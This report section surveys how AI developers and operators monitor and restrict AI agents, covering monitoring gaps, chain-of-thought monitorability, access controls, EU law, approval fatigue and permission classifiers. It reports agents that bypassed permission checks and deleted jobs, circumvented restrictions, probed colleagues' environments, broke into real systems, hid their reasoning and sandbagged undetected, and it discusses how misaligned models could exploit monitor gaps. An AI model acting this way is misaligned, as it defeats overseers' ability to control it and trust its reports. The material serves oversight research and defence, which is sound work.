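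These rates would be higher if Anthropic counted sessions instead of completions. If each session had 100 completions (an invented figure), a behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 completions could affect one session in 100. The rates also include only what the monitoring found. In Anthropic's tests, the second monitor flagged five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk, and all of a set of artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour. Tests on invented misbehaviour may therefore exaggerate how well the monitor detects real misbehaviour.

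OpenAI's figure of about 1,000 moderate alerts can't be compared with other companies' figures, because it counts sessions, includes staff tests and uses OpenAI's own severity scale. Comparisons within one company are more useful. When OpenAI reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks as a simulation, its newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Some of that drop could be because Astra hides misbehaviour better, since OpenAI also found it harder to monitor.

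### The agents nobody was watching

Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's offline monitoring didn't cover this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many jobs. According to ai.rud.is, people discovered the agents only because of the deletion.

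Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping permission checks. When it wrote the report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all work on such clusters.

Anthropic acknowledges other gaps in the monitoring. In April it did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which has separate monitors. In August it also excluded some non-coding work. Anthropic admits that an agent that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It withholds the details so that future models don't learn them from the internet. Outside testers have also found weaknesses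 in company monitors, and some of these have been fixed.

When Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, the models did not name the ones the company already knew about. Anthropic therefore treats these gaps as a random loss of coverage that a model is unlikely to exploit. That assumption is risky because Anthropic expects its models to keep improving, and because a model that wanted to exploit a gap would have a reason not to mention it. thezvi argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks, so that a misbehaving agent can't count on any area going unchecked.

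Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably reveal itself by acting more than once. Suppose it has *n* good opportunities to do harm and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it takes exactly one is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and even then only about 37% for large *n*. The model is therefore more likely than not to act either never or at least twice, and a second attempt gives the monitors another chance to catch it.

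But this doesn't establish that a model that acts at all will probably act again. At *p* = 1/*n*, the chance of never acting is also about 37%, so when the model does act, it acts just once about 58% of the time. That share is higher for a model that acts more rarely. Offline monitoring also mainly protects against harm that people can reverse, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a single irreversible act could defeat it.

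### From reading the record to stopping the agent

OpenAI has since added monitoring that can intervene while an agent is working. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's checks on single actions could miss rule-breaking spread over many steps. The company paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the session as it develops and can pause the agent and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the agent continue.

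OpenAI then reran a small set of past cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including one agent's unjustified attempt to get into computing environments belonging to other employees. Some security teams would rate that attempt as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access to the model and, by 20 July, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks.

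That month OpenAI disclosed that other models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said the monitors had previously covered "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use. This is vaguer than the 99.9% it gave in March, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

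OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the stronger Astra class, it requires monitoring of all use with tools. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI was also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

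By September, OpenAI said it monitored all internal use of Astra and similar models, and these models had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. According to eWeek, such measures added 20% to computing costs during development.

Anthropic announced similar changes on 31 August, after Claude models had also reached real systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use involving its frontier models, but gives no new percentages. Anthropic was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, which was part of what went wrong on the cluster. For evaluations, it added a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it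 runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic admitted that its earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### If the reasoning becomes harder to read

Both companies rely heavily on the chain of thought, which is useful only while models write down what they are really doing. Developers try not to reward or penalise a model for its written reasoning during training, because this could teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic has accidentally rewarded or penalised written reasoning several times. According to thezvi, the company estimated that the error affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it believes the error made Mythos Preview harder to monitor.

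OpenAI reports a similar decline in Astra. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. OpenAI stressed that it had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, was less reassured, saying that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to the news site Transformer.

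A monitor can still work well from actions alone. In a test where agents attempted a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one, Anthropic's second monitor caught 97% of attempts when the agent wrote out its reasoning and 94% when it did not. These results date from April and cover a fixed set of attempts. A more capable agent might disguise its actions as well as its reasoning.

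## How do organisations restrict and check the AI agents they put to work?

Most organisations that deploy an agent did not train its model and have little say in how the model behaves, but they do decide what the agent can access and what it may do there. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates on a company's devices. The company lets it write to the whole file system. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting a record that investigators might have needed.

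The company could have let the agent write only to the folders that updates change. Its software could also have checked whether the person asking had the right to delete logs. Neither safeguard required a better model, though such a model might have refused the request.

### What each control prevents

Operators use a fairly standard set of controls, most of them older than AI agents. Each control leaves some risks uncovered, so operators combine them.

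| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials (keys or passwords that open only what the task needs) | Reaching unrelated files and systems | Damage to whatever the task does need |
| Read-only access | Changing or deleting data | Leaking data, or misleading the person who reads the agent's report |
| Separate test and live systems | Mistakes in trial runs that affect real customers | Mistakes that appear only in live use |
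| Sandbox (an isolated computing environment) | Harm to other machines from code the agent runs | Harm through any connection the operator leaves open |
| List of permitted actions | Actions that nobody planned for | Misuse of a permitted action |
| Limits on steps and spending | Endless loops and runaway bills | Harm done in a single cheap step |
| Logs the agent can't edit | Hiding what happened | The harm itself |
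| Backups the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, payments and messages already sent |
| A way to stop the agent | Further harm once somebody notices | Everything before that |

Narrow credentials do the most to limit the damage from any one failure, but operators have to decide whose permissions an agent should have. A calendar assistant should have access only to the meetings of the person using it. If an agent has wider access than its users, they can get it to do things they couldn't do themselves, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. In another of the agencies' invented scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

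Permissions also go out of date. The agencies describe a customer support agent that checks its permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who later compromises one of its components can keep using the old approvals. Because the company hasn't separated its agents, the attacker can then move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would stop the attacker from using the old approvals, and separating the agents would make it much harder to move between them.

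Listing the actions an agent may take guards against unexpected shortcuts better than listing the ones it may not. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a server running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require restarts. A list of forbidden actions would prevent this only if someone had anticipated it, while a list of permitted actions blocks everything left off it, including useful actions that nobody thought to add.

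Agents that hand unclear tasks back and forth can keep planning and calling tools until they exhaust the system's resources. Limits on steps and spending stop them, even if nobody has worked out what went wrong yet.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause problems, for instance if it has deleted the old customer records but not yet written the new ones. Australia's standard for government agencies, introduced in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, therefore pairs kill switches with ways to restore the last known safe state. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the joint guidance recommends human approval before actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

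For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents agree before one acts. This check is less reliable if the agents run on similar models, which tend to make the same mistakes. The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to widen their access gradually. Many operators had already exceeded these limits when the guidance appeared.

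### What operators report doing

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies widely between questions.

Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The interviews help explain these low numbers, since in 16 of the 20 cases the team had laid out the workflow in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each part by itself but can't change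 the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox.

The teams also used several of the controls in the table. One team's agent investigated faults in live systems but could only read those systems and write bug reports for engineers. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, which is the standard remedy for the confused deputy problem. Three teams ran automated checks on an agent's changes in a sandbox before they reached live systems.

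Operators relied mostly on people to judge whether an agent's work was correct. Of 31 respondents, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. The 74% includes human checks during development, so it doesn't measure how many operators approve each action in live use. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Some had the judge rate its confidence in each answer, sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

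Delays from real-time checks may also be easier to tolerate than operators fear. Two-thirds of the 53 respondents who answered a question about speed could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Waiting for a monitor matters little when an agent prepares paperwork overnight.

The interviewed teams gave security less attention than the quality of the agent's work, and tended to assume that limits such as read-only access would also keep the agent secure. Such limits work reasonably well against accidents but less well against an attacker who wants information, since 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data and an agent can reveal a secret without write access.

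These figures are best read as describing careful early adopters. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers relied on what the teams told them and did not inspect the systems. With 31 answers, chance alone could move the 74% by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The ten-step figure is probably the most out of date, because agents can now work alone for much longer than they could in 2025. Anthropic's more recent figures on human involvement count tool calls instead of systems, so they can't be used to tell how much the ten-step figure has changed.

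### What the makers of agents disclose

Many operators buy a ready-made agent and depend on its maker to tell them what protections it has. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135. Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, with 66% of items missing, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants with tools. The business agents often start automatically when an email arrives or a record changes, and run without human involvement.

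| What the maker documents publicly | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, and not only its model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

A company may have a control that it hasn't documented publicly. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Even so, an operator that can't find out whether a product has a sandbox has to plan as if it has none.

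Four of the 30 agents (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once, or withdraw them from use. A manager may hesitate to stop one misbehaving agent if that means stopping twenty useful ones too. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit, so a user might not discover until late that an agent had been running in a loop.

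Only four of the 30 agents, all made by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, have their own safety reports. Most of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety tests. The shortage of reports on the agents themselves still matters, because tests of a model reveal little about what happens once another company connects it to a customer database and gives it a memory. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight items, while Moonshot AI and Manus each provided information on only one.

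Checks can also be missed because an agent's maker and its buyer could each reasonably assume that the other has done them. HubSpot's customers, for example, build Breeze agents by filling in templates. The agents ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will find for the agents, and the customers can't inspect the OpenAI model that the agents use.

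### What makes monitoring hard

Restrictions set before launch need continued checking, because the agent's work, its users and often its model all change. In a study for NIST, Rao and colleagues collected the difficulties of this checking from three online workshops and a review of 87 papers. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, included 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring.

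| Category | What the operator checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | There are often no known correct answers to compare with |
| Operations | Whether the service and its infrastructure stay reliable | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | How people use the system, and whether its output is clear and good | Most users ignore surveys, and unhappy ones are likeliest to reply |
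| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | A model may behave differently when it is monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | The rules keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one case |

The lack of known correct answers, which engineers call ground truth, affects almost everything else. A coding agent is relatively easy to check because the operator can run its code and see whether the tests pass. If an agent prepares insurance requests, the operator may learn of an error only when an insurer delays a patient's approval weeks later. Until then, the operator can count how many requests the agent completed but not how many it got right.

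Without ground truth, operators also struggle to notice when an agent is slowly getting worse. They can have staff check a sample, but small samples are noisy. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of cases and staff check 100 cases a week (invented figures). They will find two errors a week on average, but four or more in about one week in seven, even if the error rate stays the same. If the rate doubles to 4%, they will find four a week on average, so four errors in a single week could come from either rate. Operators need a record of normal performance and a rule for how large a change should trigger a review, and workshop participants said that both were often lacking.

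When something goes wrong, scattered logs make the cause harder to find. One task may pass through the operator's software, the model developer's servers and several outside tools, each of which keeps its own records or none. If three agents shared the work, the operator may have to match up all the available records to learn which agent made the mistake. Keeping the records in one place helps, but records of an agent's reasoning can be long and repetitive, and they can contain personal data that the operator has no right to share.

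Participants also complained that monitoring was expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and that qualified staff were hard to find. Vendors add AI features to existing products faster than customers can review them, and some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employers can't see. Participants disagreed or were unsure about basic questions, such as who should monitor a system, how often, and who has to fix the problems found.

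Rao and colleagues do not estimate how many operators have each problem, and the workshops were not a representative sample. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as operators or distributors, though people could choose more than one role. The workshop comments dealt more with human factors and less with security than the papers did. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers may be neglecting how people and AI systems work together.

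### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act will make some of these practices compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A company would normally have to comply if its agent ranks job applicants, but not if the agent writes code or issues refunds.

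The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's current text on human oversight, covers how high-risk systems are built. It binds the "provider", the company that puts the finished system on the market, which may have built it on another company's model. The provider must enable the system's overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

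The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the operator's own duties. An operator must:

- follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- monitor the system, and if it may pose a risk even when used as instructed, stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities
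- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell employees and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

Operators must also report serious incidents. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

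The duty to keep logs covers only logs that the operator controls, and when a company buys an agent as an online service, the seller may hold most of them. The stop button would be a real change for some products, because many of the agents in the 2025 index had no documented way to stop them.

Neither article applies yet, because an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

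Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside these rules for years by leaving it largely unchanged. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, and possibly to delay improvements after it.

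## Does having a person approve or review the work catch errors?

Many operators rely on a person to approve an agent's actions or check its answers, and EU law will require human oversight of high-risk systems. This catches an error only if the person notices it and acts on it. The best evidence on approvals comes from coding agents, whose makers can record every prompt and interruption. For checking answers, it comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and counted how many followed it.

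### How users supervise an agent as they gain experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined the use of Claude Code, which at the time required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turn length at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

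Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls by other companies' agents came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that 73% had a person involved. The share with a person involved fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, and perhaps better, by watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving routine steps. But the same numbers would appear if these users checked less. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention.

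The reasons for interrupting don't show whether review catches errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a heavy user who may have trusted Claude from the start.

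Following the same users over time would show whether people become more trusting or whether trusting users are more likely to stay. A better test would plant harmless imitations of bad actions at random in the sessions of new and experienced users, and count how many each group stops in time. Researchers could also compare the two groups' harm per session on tasks of similar difficulty.

Anthropic had no such data. It studied only its own models, over a few months. Claude assigned most of the labels, and Anthropic could not see customers' later reviews.

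A survey suggests that developers check a coding agent's actions less carefully than its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

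### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive, because most of what an agent proposes is fine. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. Approval rates can be high even when boredom isn't a factor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about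 99% of the requests it sees.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual actions. This shows they are willing to reject Claude's work, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, which may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic measured attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

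People probably protect their own systems better than the 13.6% suggests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic had a product to promote. The decline over a session is stronger evidence of fatigue, though testers who completed more than 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

People did much better in an experiment with plainer prompts and milder actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

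| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model approves safe actions and refers the rest to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user's own rules decide (allow, ask or never) | 11 | 40% |

The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the users, who approved nearly half of them. The group that set its own rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. So fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions here, although 18 prompts in a couple of minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue.

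Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since people seem to have allowed actions they hadn't requested but didn't mind. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, allows the agent to run whatever the script contains.

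Some users respond to the many permission prompts by turning them off. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Doctors also follow wrong advice, even when they have the expertise to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

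Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The group whose advice contained serious errors, planted by the researchers, did significantly worse than the group whose advice had none. Neither group worked without AI, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the second group. However, in a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

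In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their answers. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already convinced by the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Even so, citations can evidently make a wrong answer more convincing, which is a problem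 for any operator that relies on them to make review easier.

Showing reviewers the model's reasoning may not help them catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a misleading AI answer did no better after they saw the chain of thought behind it.

Over-reliance was much rarer in one trial of AI-assisted pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in only 12 of those. Access to the evidence can't fully explain the difference, because the pathologists could check each suggestion against the tissue images, but the radiologists had the mammograms too.

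A person working with an AI system often does worse than the system alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human–AI teams on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published the same year in which physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI still did not clearly beat AI alone.

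A reviewer can still be useful despite these averages. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, a person who overrules it too often lowers average accuracy but may still catch an error that would have killed someone. Few of the trials are large enough to measure how often reviewers catch such rare errors.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Studies of code review provide more evidence about reviewers' habits than about the errors they miss. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The paper also cites a finding that teams accept code changes co-written with AI faster than purely human ones, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. This could be because they review the changes carelessly, or because people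 use AI for simpler changes.

In another study, which Wu and colleagues cite, developers told interviewers that they found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests instead. This is reasonable when the tests are good, but tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. A study could measure more directly how well review catches errors by planting known bugs in code from people and from agents, then counting how many of the bugs reviewers find.

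### Classifiers that approve actions

The makers of coding agents are now replacing most permission prompts with classifiers. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that interactive sessions on every plan now start in it. It handles an action in up to four steps:

1. Reading and searching files need no review. Nor do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo.
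2. A model gives a quick yes or no on everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt.
3. If it says block, it considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still says block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's arguments and instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. As a result, though, the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of the job the agent is trying to delete.

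The second look in step 3 cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises misses from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real overreaching actions. That set had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

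OpenAI's Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions need review. The reviewing agent denies seven, Codex finds another way in four of those cases, and the user decides the other three.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small model to review the agent's actions. The model can open files before deciding whether to block an action. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report how often it allows actions it should have blocked, or how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

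An outside test gave much worse results than the companies' own tests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs, then repeated the checks after adding a sentence stating the task's limits.

| Test | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
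|---|---|---|
| *Companies' own tests* | | |
| Claude Code, 10,000 real actions | 0.4% | |
| Claude Code, 52 real overreaching actions | | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Codex, real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% | |
| Codex, artificial overreach | | 9.7% |
| *Yang and colleagues, original requests* | | |
| Claude Code | 37% | 54% |
| Codex | 10% | 93% |
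| Qwen Code | 31% | 80% |
| *Yang and colleagues, limits stated* | | |
| Claude Code | 2% | 8% |
| Codex | 3% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 2% | 20% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker could have known those rules, so the high miss rates partly reflect the design of the test. The miss rates still matter because real requests are often just as vague. The samples were also small, with only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code.

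Stating the limits also changed the agents' behaviour. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 operations tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. For an operator, writing clearer instructions is cheaper than improving the classifier and may do more good. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help.

People and classifiers therefore have different weaknesses. Users know whose files are whose but may not read the prompt, while a classifier checks every action but can't apply a limit that nobody wrote down. Both can miss an effect that isn't visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool, auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The researchers' remedy was to run the command in a sandbox first and show the reviewer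 what changed, which added about half a second to each allowed command.

Evidence from real use favours auto mode over manual approval, but not decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

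Willison objects to relying on AI for this kind of protection because an AI check may not give the same verdict every time. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, he prefers sandboxes with fixed limits on files and network access. He also noted that auto mode lets an agent install the software packages a project lists, so a compromised package would get through. The newsletter replies that many users would otherwise run their agents with no checks at all. Operators can use both an AI check and a sandbox, and the sandbox also reduces the number of decisions people have to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Anthropic found its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

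### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also ask the user before it acts on a guess, which helps most with the unstated limits that classifiers miss. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

In 35% of these stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches. It stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval before acting in 11%. Users may think more carefully about a choice between approaches than about a permission prompt, judging by how often they reject plans.

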